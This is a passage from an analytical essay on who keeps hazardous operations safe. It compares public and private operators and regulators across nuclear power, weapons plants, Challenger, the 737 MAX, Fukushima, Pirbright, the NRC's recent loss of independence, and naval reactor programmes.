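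*Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (Bier, Joosten and colleagues, 2001) examined American aviation, American railways and British nuclear power for the American nuclear regulator. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, the research found no widespread lapses in safety after deregulation.

Benson's international data allow a rougher comparison of owners. He measured availability, which is the share of a reactor's maximum output that it supplied or could have supplied, and the share lost to unplanned problems under the plant managers' control. These are his averages for 2009 to 2018, alongside each country's main type of operator.

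| Country | Main operators | Available (%) | Unplanned losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly investor-owned companies | 90.8 | 1.9 |
| China | State companies | 89.0 | 0.9 |
| Russia | State company | 81.0 | 2.7 |
| South Korea | State company | 80.8 | 1.5 |
| France | EDF, controlled by the French state | 75.4 | 8.9 |
| United Kingdom | Mostly EDF, selling into a competitive market | 74.6 | 13.3 |

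Whether operators are state-owned or private does not predict how much output these countries lost to unplanned problems. Chinese and South Korean state companies lost less than American operators, while EDF, also state-owned, lost far more. EDF did no better in Britain's competitive market than at home, but the comparison is unfair because most British reactors have an unusual gas-cooled design.

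Benson found that the clearest gains from market reform were in the United States and Canada. Availability at private reactors there rose by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points after their owners separated them from the regulated business of transmitting and distributing power. Government-owned reactors gained about 11 points from separation and a competitive market together, which suggests that incentives mattered more than ownership. The evidence is weak, however. His North American comparison of private and public ownership rests on three plants, one of them leased rather than sold, and he calls the whole analysis preliminary. An alternative method gave smaller effects, possibly zero, but he doubted that he had coded it correctly.

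### What shutdown counts leave out

A reliable system can still be unsafe, because even an accurate count of malfunctions measures only part of the danger. The rate of severe accidents is the rate of malfunctions multiplied by the chance that a malfunction gets past every remaining barrier. If an owner halves the number of malfunctions but lets the backup systems decay, so that each malfunction is three times as likely to become a disaster, the rate of disasters rises by half even though the safety statistics improve.

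*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports that nuclear events became less frequent after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but the distribution of their severity did not change significantly. Each event was about as likely as before to become a very costly one. If the same was true of the reactor sales, fewer initiating events would mean proportionately fewer catastrophes, but there have been too few severe accidents to check this. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) puts the rate of significant events at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or roughly one a year for 400 reactors, and concludes that it was too early to judge whether the risk had fallen after Fukushima.

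An unplanned shutdown is also ambiguous, because it means both that something went wrong and that the operator or an automatic system responded by stopping the reactor. Operators who hesitate to stop will record fewer shutdowns, and they have a reason to hesitate when the owner loses $720,000 a day. Before 2011, Japanese reactors had among the lowest rates of unplanned shutdowns in the world, but those rates did not measure whether the sea wall at Fukushima was high enough.

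The profit motive that Hausman describes gives owners a reason to fix faults that stop production, such as a leaking pump, because those faults lose them money immediately. The motive is weaker for a hazard such as a sea wall that is too low, which costs the owner nothing until a wave overtops it. Even then, the owner's liability is limited by its assets.

### A launch schedule and a rival aircraft

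Accident inquiries can show how pressure reaches decision-makers, which statistics on malfunctions cannot. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), and a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Officials at NASA, the American space agency, challenged the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the objection.

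The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. It also described the strain of the flight schedule at NASA, which had flown nine missions in 1985 and was trying to reach 24 a year by 1990. Crews were running short of training time, and technicians were taking parts out of one shuttle to fly another. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage easier to accept.

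In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had largely followed NASA's own rules, and that years of small compromises had made O-ring damage seem normal. She disputed the idea that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. If she is right, the problem is harder to fix, because replacing the managers would not have removed it.

Hart and colleagues imagined a public official who stops a manager from making harmful cuts. At NASA, public officials pushed to go ahead even though engineers at a private company wanted to stop.

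Competition put similar pressure on Boeing when it developed the 737 MAX. In late 2010 its European rival, Airbus, began offering a version of the A320 that burned less fuel. Boeing responded in 2011 by updating its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

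A 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee listed production pressure first among the causes of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave Boeing a strong reason to present the new plane as almost the same as the old one. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, even though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

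Boeing stayed in business after the 737 MAX crisis, whose cost it put at nearly $19 billion in January 2020, so it was not judgment-proof in any ordinary sense. Its customers also failed to protect the public. Hart and colleagues expect competition to make private suppliers maintain quality when buyers can judge it. Airlines could judge fuel consumption and training costs very well, and Boeing competed on those, but they could not judge software that Boeing had not described to their pilots.

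Before their disasters, Boeing was racing a competitor and NASA was trying to meet the flight rate it had promised to justify the shuttle's cost. These cases suggest that public ownership does not remove production pressure. Two disasters cannot show whether private or public owners give in to it more often. Investigators look for pressure after an accident and usually find it, but nobody investigates the launches that went ahead on schedule and returned safely.

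### A commercial buyer for Russian weapons uranium

Pressure to profit can also conflict with a security task, as it did at the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a uranium enrichment company that American law exempts from required federal ownership. Congress created USEC in 1992 as a state-owned corporation that the government could later sell. It took over two plants, in Kentucky and Ohio, that the government had built for the weapons programme, and used them to enrich uranium for power reactors.

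The government also made USEC its agent for a 1993 agreement with Russia. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons into reactor fuel over twenty years, and the United States would buy the fuel. Faster dilution was better for security, but each Russian delivery displaced fuel that USEC's own plants could have made, and the less those plants produced, the more each unit cost.

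The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed the sale because of this conflict. He later wrote in *Globalization and Its Discontents* (2002) that USEC had turned down a Russian offer of larger deliveries. If he is right, the company was already putting its commercial interest first while the state still owned it, perhaps because its managers expected to run a private company soon.

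The government privatised USEC in July 1998 and raised about $1.9 billion. Within months, Russia held back deliveries because USEC now paid only for enrichment, not for the natural uranium in the fuel, and Russia could not find buyers for that uranium at a price it would accept. Congress provided $325 million to buy the uranium. By 1999 the market price of enrichment had fallen below the price USEC had agreed to pay Russia. The company asked the government for about $200 million and said it might give up its role as agent. The Clinton administration refused to pay, and USEC stayed on.

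Hart and colleagues had described this kind of problem eight months before the sale. They argued that a government should not contract out its foreign policy, because it cannot write a contract that covers everything it will later want, and the contractor can demand payment for each change of plan.

The agreement still survived. USEC and Russia settled on market-linked prices in 2002, and by the last delivery in 2013 Russia had diluted all 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 warheads. USEC filed for bankruptcy a few months later. Privatisation had cost the government money and put the deliveries at risk. The government could probably have avoided most of the conflict by selling the enrichment business and handling the Russian purchases itself, because a buyer with no plants to keep running would have had no reason to want less Russian uranium.

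## Who checks the operator

Stronger profit incentives did no visible harm to safety at American reactors, where a strict regulator could close an unsafe plant. Many operators of dangerous plants have had no regulator with that power. Its absence is most obvious when the operator belongs to the state, because one part of the state then has to check another.

### Can a government regulate itself?

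In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued, in *Can the government regulate itself?*, that an agency has more trouble regulating another agency than regulating a company. They worked from examples, which Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, groups under four obstacles:

- The regulator cannot cut off an agency's money. Officials can threaten a private hospital with the loss of its public insurance payments, but Congress funds the veterans' hospitals directly.
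- An agency has other goals to plead. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company that sells cheap electricity to a poor region, polluted more than most private utilities and could reply that cleaner plants would raise its customers' bills.
- The regulator does not control another agency's budget, staff or structure, whereas the government can cancel a company's contract or take the company to court.
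- Agencies have allies elsewhere in government, and most constitutional scholars thought that courts could not settle a dispute between two of them.

Wilson and Rachal concluded that people who want more regulation may have to leave daily management in private hands, since "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". The TVA soon provided another example. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped it from completing a dam that threatened an endangered fish, and in 1979 Congress exempted the dam from the law.

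Koppell objects that they gave no evidence that companies are any easier to regulate. A threat to stop a private hospital's payments is hard to carry out, because its patients would suffer. The regulators of private firms also have competing goals, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it had to promote airlines as well as keep them safe. Koppell's own small comparison of published case studies found no dramatic difference between public and private organisations, although the culture of regulation and the role of the courts seemed to differ.

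### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

Konisky and Teodoro supplied the missing comparison in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, almost forty years after the original article. They assume that an operator complies with a rule if compliance costs less than the expected penalty for breaking it. A company can often pass the cost on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or prices. A public manager also has less to fear from a violation, because it will not drive away shareholders and is less likely to lead to a penalty.

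The regulator has its own calculation. Let T be the cost to the regulator of tolerating a violation, c the cost of imposing a penalty, and s the chance that the violator gets the penalty overturned. If a lost appeal costs as much as tolerating the violation would have, the regulator should impose the penalty when

c + s·T < T

If T is 10 and c is 4, the left side is 6 for a company with a 20 per cent chance of winning its appeal, so the regulator punishes it. For an agency with friends in the legislature and a 70 per cent chance of winning, the left side is 11, so the regulator does not punish it.

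Konisky and Teodoro tested this on American environmental records. Their air-pollution sample covered 3,102 power plants, 346 of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, 186 of them public, from 2000 to 2011. Their drinking-water sample covered 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013, and all but 480 were public. They used regressions to compare public and private facilities of the same kind in the same state and year, controlling for size, earlier violations and enforcement, and the county's income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up.

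| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations of water rules | 14% more | Yes |
| Water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
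| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The gaps in air violations are small in absolute terms, at about one percentage point each, while the gap in fines is about five points. The gaps in water violations are larger than the reported percentages suggest, because Konisky and Teodoro calculated the difference for an average utility in Colorado, which would have few violations, and divided it by the higher average for the whole sample. Their coefficients imply that a public utility commits about 1.6 times as many health violations as a similar private one (e⁰·⁴⁸) and 1.7 times as many monitoring violations (e⁰·⁵⁵).

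The evidence on violations is fairly good, but the evidence on lenient punishment rests mainly on fines. When the two researchers widened the air sample to every large polluter, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, which, unlike a national weapons programme, may be short of money. But the water results also held for federal facilities.

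The study is better evidence about how regulators and public operators treat each other than about how often public or private operators have disasters. A monitoring violation is usually a missed water sample or a late report. A manager who tolerates these may be careless about other safety routines, but a utility can also file every report on time and still have a dam that is too weak.

Konisky did not think the results settled the case for private ownership. He told Indiana University that privatisation could reduce accountability (*Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*). In their policy brief *Can government regulate itself?*, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) suggest subsidies to help public agencies comply and better incentives for the people who regulate them.

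Another possible remedy is to make the agency hold a licence, as the TVA does for its reactors. In 1985 the TVA shut all five of its working reactors because of safety problems, and it needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to restart them. None restarted until 1988. The NRC could keep the reactors closed, although it could not put the TVA out of business.

### Bomb factories that regulated themselves

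No outside regulator had that power over the American weapons plants. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned them and judged their safety, and from 1954 it also licensed and promoted private reactors. AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes how critics in the 1960s found the AEC's rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety, siting and pollution. In hearings on emergency cooling in 1972 and 1973, some of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted the rules it was defending.

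By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the licensing of commercial reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Promotion and the weapons plants went to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department. The Energy Department therefore set the plants' production targets, wrote their safety rules and inspected them. It also indemnified the contractors who ran the plants.

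In practice, the US Department of Energy did little safety checking of its own. After the Chernobyl accident, it asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to examine the reactors that made its weapons material. The reviewers reported in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to find safety problems, partly because the contractors' staff knew more than its own.

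Other regulators had trouble enforcing their rules at the Energy Department's plants. The department claimed that atomic energy law exempted its plants from the rules on hazardous waste, until a federal court rejected the claim in 1984. The Justice Department maintained that one federal agency could not sue another. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly waived the federal government's immunity. Congress waived that immunity for hazardous waste later that year.

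On 6 June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver where the company Rockwell made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. An internal Energy Department memo from 1986 had described some of the plant's waste facilities as illegal. The plant stopped plutonium work in late 1989 and never returned to full production. Rockwell lost its contract and in 1992 pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

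The raid fits Wilson and Rachal's argument closely. Prosecutors could charge Rockwell because it was a company, but they had no comparable way to charge the department that owned the plant and supervised the work. Members of the grand jury wanted to indict individuals at both organisations, but the prosecutors refused.

Congress established the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as an outside check on the weapons plants. Its five members and technical staff inspect the plants. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them, issue a licence or impose a fine. The Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation, and if the danger is severe, the board also sends its recommendation to the President.

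Secretaries have accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations, at least in part, but the department can be slow to carry them out. In 1994 the board urged the department to stabilise the plutonium and other dangerous materials left in tanks and containers when weapons production stopped, and the work took well over a decade. The board also depends on the department's cooperation for access. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what the board could see, and Congress had to strengthen the board's right to information the following year. Such an adviser is much better than no outside inspector, but it is weakest when a secretary thinks production matters more than safety.

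### Capture before Fukushima

Private ownership does not guarantee a stronger check on the operator. TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, was a private company, but its government regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa to investigate the 2011 accident. In July 2012 the commission concluded that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

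The commission described a case of regulatory capture in which TEPCO knew far more about its plants than the officials overseeing them did, and the utilities lobbied together against new rules. The utilities feared that stricter rules would interrupt operations and help people who sued them by implying that the existing plants were unsafe. The regulators had publicly committed themselves to the view that the plants were safe, so they too had a reason to avoid new rules. In the early 1990s, when officials considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of electric power, they asked the utilities to help draft the reasons this was unnecessary.

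The commission found that by 2006 the agency and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's buildings could knock out all its power. The agency knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it but did not order it to act. Japan also revised its earthquake guidelines that year and told utilities to reassess their plants. The reassessment of Fukushima Daiichi was due in 2009, but TEPCO privately put it off until 2016, and the agency did not make it meet the deadline.

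TEPCO also withheld information from its regulator. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach nearly 16 metres at the site, but the company did not give the agency that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. Even a more independent agency would have needed either staff who could make the calculation or the power to demand TEPCO's.

It is less certain whether stronger regulation would have prevented the meltdowns. The parliamentary commission thought it could have. In 2022, however, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees, because the tsunami was so much larger than forecast that a sea wall built to meet the forecasts would probably have failed. One judge dissented, arguing that the government could also have required watertight buildings. The dissent seems more persuasive, because a regulator that took the danger seriously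 would have had more than one way to keep water away from the emergency generators.

Japan replaced the agency in 2012 with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. In 2024 the authority refused to let a utility restart a reactor at Tsuruga because there might be an active fault beneath it, its first such refusal. Moving the regulator out of the ministry seems to have made a difference, although the accident had also made refusal much easier to defend.

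### One drain at Pirbright

The Atomic Energy Commission oversaw state-owned plants and Japan's agency oversaw a private company, but each regulator belonged to an organisation that wanted the industry to grow. At Pirbright, in southern England, a state institute and a company worked on the same site under a ministry with a similar conflict of interest.

The Institute for Animal Health, which the government largely funded, studied foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in Surrey. On the same site, Merial, a private company, grew the virus in large quantities to make vaccine. The disease rarely affects people, but it spreads fast among cattle, sheep and pigs. In August 2007 it broke out on a farm a few miles away. The strain was an old one that both organisations used in their laboratories.

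Merial and the institute each treated their waste water and then sent it through a shared drain to a final treatment plant, which was supposed to kill any remaining virus. Government safety investigators found that the drain was old and leaky. They concluded that live virus had probably seeped into the soil during heavy rain, and that construction vehicles had carried contaminated mud off the site. They could not prove whose virus it was, although Merial handled far more of it. The outbreak infected animals on eight farms.

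The institute and the company had known for several years that the drain needed work but had not agreed who should pay for it. Here the mixed arrangement was worse than a public or private site might have been, because each organisation could treat the drain as partly the other's problem.

The environment and farming ministry could have settled the matter, since it licensed both laboratories to hold the virus and inspected them. But it also paid for much of the institute's work and bought vaccine from Merial, so closing the site would have cut off its own supply of research and vaccine. A ministry in that position would have had little reason to look for an expensive fault, though the leak does not prove that it went easy on its suppliers. It may simply have lacked inspectors who would think to check the drains. An official review under Bill Callaghan, a former head of the national safety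 regulator, recommended that the regulator take over the inspections, which it did in 2008.

### American reactors since 2025

The United States has partly returned to the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974. For fifty years the NRC could adopt a safety rule without the President's approval. Its five commissioners serve fixed terms, no more than three may come from one party, and the law lists only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing them.

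In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the White House cannot agree on a rule, the President decides, according to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026). An executive order in May told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on new designs within 18 months, and Energy Department officials joined the board that steers the work. In June Trump dismissed Chris Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who called the dismissal illegal. Three serving officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department.

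A separate order let companies build test reactors without going through the NRC. The Energy Department chose 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025. It approves each reactor itself, after reviewing preliminary and final safety analyses and then checking that the operator is ready. The companies pay all the costs and still need an NRC licence for commercial plants. The order set a target of three working test reactors by 4 July 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) reports that four had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by that date and a fifth followed in August. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reports that in November the department cleared the fifth, which Oklo built in Texas, for unrestricted operation.

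Supporters of the changes say the old NRC was so slow that it kept safe reactors from being built. They can point to a construction permit for a new small reactor that the NRC issued in September 2026 after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule and with fewer staff. Congressional auditors cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) found that the workforce had fallen from 2,957 to 2,477 in two years, mostly through retirements and resignations. Most of the people the auditors consulted were not worried about safety, but the auditors thought it was too soon to judge whether faster procedures had made up for the lost staff.

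Supporters also make a democratic argument. The administration holds that independent agencies use executive power without answering to the elected President. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent, because Congress has always set its budget and legal mandate, and that this is not necessarily a problem.

*The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private meeting at which former NRC commissioners and senior staff gave the opposing case. They worried that commissioners who can lose their jobs will not stand up to the White House, and that staff will stop raising problems if they expect no support. One participant pointed out that the Energy Department can change its approval process at any time and publishes far less about it than the NRC does. Another feared that a future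 president hostile to nuclear power could use the same controls against the industry. A participant added that several of the new companies did not want to join the industry's own peer-review body either.

White House review has also delayed rulemaking. The NRC's commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but according to Camacho it was still under review in February 2026.

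The most serious dispute is over what happens when a company applies to build commercial copies of a reactor that the Energy Department has approved. David Wright, then chairman of the NRC, told senators in 2025 that a department lawyer had said the NRC would more or less "rubber-stamp" such designs, and that he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the lawyer had proposed only that the two agencies review designs at the same time. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes the NRC as saying that it will still carry out an independent review and that its safety requirements have not changed.

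In November the NRC also moved to narrow the work of its outside panel of reactor safety experts, which dates from the 1950s. The new rule, described in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), would have the panel concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop reviewing every licence renewal. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would focus the panel's expertise where it matters most.

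None of this shows that American reactors have become less safe. Reusing good test data is sensible, and the early pilot tests ran at almost no power, so there was little radioactive material to escape. But starting a reactor on time is little evidence that the Energy Department would have refused an unsafe one. The department had a presidential deadline to meet and was promoting the same companies whose safety analyses it approved, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once did. The safety board that oversees the weapons plants covers only defence facilities, so the pilot reactors have no equivalent overseer. A better test of the NRC's independence will come when it has a good technical reason to reject a design that the department has already approved.

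### Who inspects an international operator

An international operator is even harder to check, because its host country usually cannot enforce national law against it. CERN, for example, runs particle accelerators in tunnels under the border between France and Switzerland. The machines produce radiation and make some of their own parts radioactive, though the hazard is far smaller than at a power reactor. CERN's treaties with both countries protect its premises from entry without consent, and it writes its own safety rules.

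France, Switzerland and CERN signed an agreement on radiation protection and safety in 2010, which took effect in 2011. CERN gives safety files on its installations to the French nuclear safety authority and the Swiss public health office, which examine them and visit the site together. They can press CERN to make changes, but they cannot fine it or close it, as they could a domestic operator. They have some leverage because both countries are members of CERN and it cannot easily move its tunnels.

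This arrangement suits ordinary radiation hazards, where all three parties broadly agree on what safe practice is. It was less suited to the fear that CERN's largest accelerator, which started up in 2008, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, four of whom worked there, to assess the danger. They concluded there was none, because cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic throughout the history of the universe without destroying planets or stars. Outside physicists on CERN's scientific policy committee endorsed the finding. The argument is strong, but no regulator outside CERN had the authority to decide whether it was strong enough. Opponents went to court in Hawaii and Germany without success.

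The founders of an international body can choose a stricter arrangement. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, belongs to an international organisation whose members include the European Union, the United States, Russia and China. The 2006 treaty that created the organisation requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety and licensing. In January 2022 the French regulator used that law to stop the organisation from welding the reactor's vacuum vessel together until it had answered questions about radiation shielding and the weight on the foundations.

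## Two systems with long safety records: naval reactors and power-plant peer review

The US Navy's reactor office sets its own safety rules and judges whether it has followed them, as the weapons plants did, yet it has run reactors since the 1950s without a known reactor accident. American power companies agreed in 1979 to inspect one another's nuclear plants and have not had a meltdown since. Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether an organisation can earn such a record or only have it through luck.

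### Can any organisation avoid accidents?

The argument began with the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. The pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether an electrical signal was being sent to the valve. The reactor was losing water fast, but the operators thought it had too much, so they cut back the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted.

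The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). In his normal-accident theory, he argued that any system that is both complex and tightly coupled will have a serious accident sooner or later, however good its managers are. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see, and tightly coupled if one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. He wanted governments to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, so in his view no custodian is fit to hold them.

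Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. Accidents in aircraft carrier operations, air traffic control and electricity supply were much rarer than the danger would suggest. Their high-reliability research found some common habits: leaders put safety first, important equipment and checks have backups, crews train constantly, everyone studies near misses, and the people nearest a problem can act on it. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

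The researchers chose only a few organisations, all of which had already succeeded. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Air traffic control, for example, is not very tightly coupled, because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake.

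Three Mile Island itself gives some support to the optimists. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps, but they noticed the problem in time. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. Better communication might have prevented the accident, which Perrow blamed on the system.

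The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons, where discipline, money and constant training should have prevented accidents if they could do so anywhere. He found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead. Pilots were preparing to take off in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

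Sometimes a safety measure created the danger it was meant to prevent. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so its crew could report whether a break in communications meant an attack. In 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' design made a nuclear explosion unlikely, but one would have destroyed the radar and looked like an attack.

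Sagan gives three reasons for such events in *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract on the same research. Backups can share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly, and people with careers and budgets to protect do not learn freely from mistakes. In his 1993 book, *The limits of safety*, he concludes that backups, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe.

Defenders of high-reliability research can reply that none of these events led to an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan credits individuals' common sense for this more than the system. The archives are not enough to determine how much credit each deserves, but they show that a clean record can hide many near misses. It is therefore more useful to ask what a successful organisation does differently from a similar one that failed.

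### One office for every American naval reactor

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, began the American programme in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. His office, now called Naval Reactors, is responsible for a reactor from its design to its disposal. Naval Reactors (2025) lists radiation control, environmental safety and the selection, training and assignment of staff among its duties, all run by a small headquarters. If a pump fails, the office cannot blame another agency, because it approved the pump and the crew's training. According to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*, private companies design and make the main components, to stricter standards than those for civilian plants because the machinery must survive battle and the crew live close to the reactor.

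The director of the naval reactors programme is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term and a second post in the Energy Department. Most naval officers change jobs every two or three years, often before anyone can tell whether they cut corners. A director who expects to stay for eight years is more likely to have to deal with the results of cutting corners. The current director, Houston (2024), told senators he was in the first year of his term. The Navy and Energy secretaries can agree to shorten or extend the term. John Richardson left in 2015 after less than three years to become head of the Navy.

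The director interviews officer candidates, as Rickover did. Recruits spend about six months in the classroom and another six on a working training reactor. Examiners from outside the ship later test each crew. According to the U.S. Navy, the programme trained more than 3,800 officers and 14,600 sailors under Frank Caldwell, Richardson's successor.

Captains report even minor reactor problems to the director, and the office's representatives at shipyards answer to him rather than to local managers. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 cited the office as a model for NASA, partly because its managers have to seek out dissenting technical opinions. NASA's officials had challenged dissenters on the night before the Challenger launch.

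The system does not always work. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a training site, where the cheating had gone on for years.

### What the Navy's record leaves out

The programme has operated 273 reactors for a total of more than 7,700 reactor-years, according to *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, an article from DVIDS, the American military's news service. If reactor accidents happened independently at an average rate of one in 2,600 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would be about e⁻³, or 5 per cent. The record therefore makes a higher rate unlikely, but it is too short to establish a rate as low as one in a million reactor-years.

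The safety record also covers only reactor accidents. The United States has lost two nuclear submarines, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with 228 people aboard. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* attributes neither loss to a reactor accident. But Navy investigators thought that a burst pipe had probably let water into Thresher and led to an automatic reactor shutdown, which left the submarine without the power it needed to reach the surface. A shutdown normally makes a reactor safer, but it may endanger a submarine that is under water. The Navy later shortened the procedure for restarting a reactor.

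In 1961, an Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed three operators. The accident is evidence against any claim that state ownership made American reactors safe, though it does not count against the Navy's record.

Much of the evidence comes from the programme itself. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) assesses the programme's effect on the environment, but all three authors work for the programme and its director approved their report. Congressional auditors have also reviewed the programme's laboratories and land sites. They found no significant safety or environmental deficiencies there in 1991, when the Energy Department was in serious trouble over its weapons plants.

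Naval Reactors may have done better than the weapons plants because it had enough of its own engineers to challenge its contractors. The Navy also had more to lose from an accident, because its crews lived beside the reactors and its ships needed permission to visit foreign ports.

### Reactor accidents on Soviet submarines

The Soviet navy was also a state programme with military discipline and a generous claim on the national budget. World Nuclear Association describes three of its worst reactor accidents:

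- In 1961 the submarine K-19 lost cooling at sea. Eight men died of radiation sickness after they worked beside the reactor to repair it.
- In 1968 K-27, which had an experimental reactor cooled by liquid metal, also lost cooling. Nine men died.
- In 1985 workers were refuelling K-431 near Vladivostok when a runaway chain reaction caused a steam explosion. Ten people died.

K-19 had no backup cooling system, so its crew had to improvise one from spare pipes. On K-431, workers lifted the reactor's lid too far and pulled up the control rods with it.

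Published counts of severe Soviet reactor accidents range from eight to ten. The true number is uncertain because the navy kept its records secret. When the environmental group Bellona (2003) asked for information about the submarine accidents to be declassified, the navy's commander replied that he knew of no open sources for it.

Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the two navies' accident records. Suppose the Soviet fleet had only eight accidents in 7,700 reactor-years, a figure that probably overstates its running time. If American reactors had been equally dangerous, the chance of no accident over the same number of reactor-years would have been e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. The American programme could have hidden a small accident, but would have struggled to hide eight like the Soviet ones.

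The comparison is strong evidence that state ownership does not determine safety, but weaker evidence about which American practice mattered most. Soviet designers were hurrying to catch up, and they shared responsibility with shipyards, ministries and the navy. Each of these differences could explain part of the gap, as could American advantages in money and manufacturing.

### Power companies inspect one another

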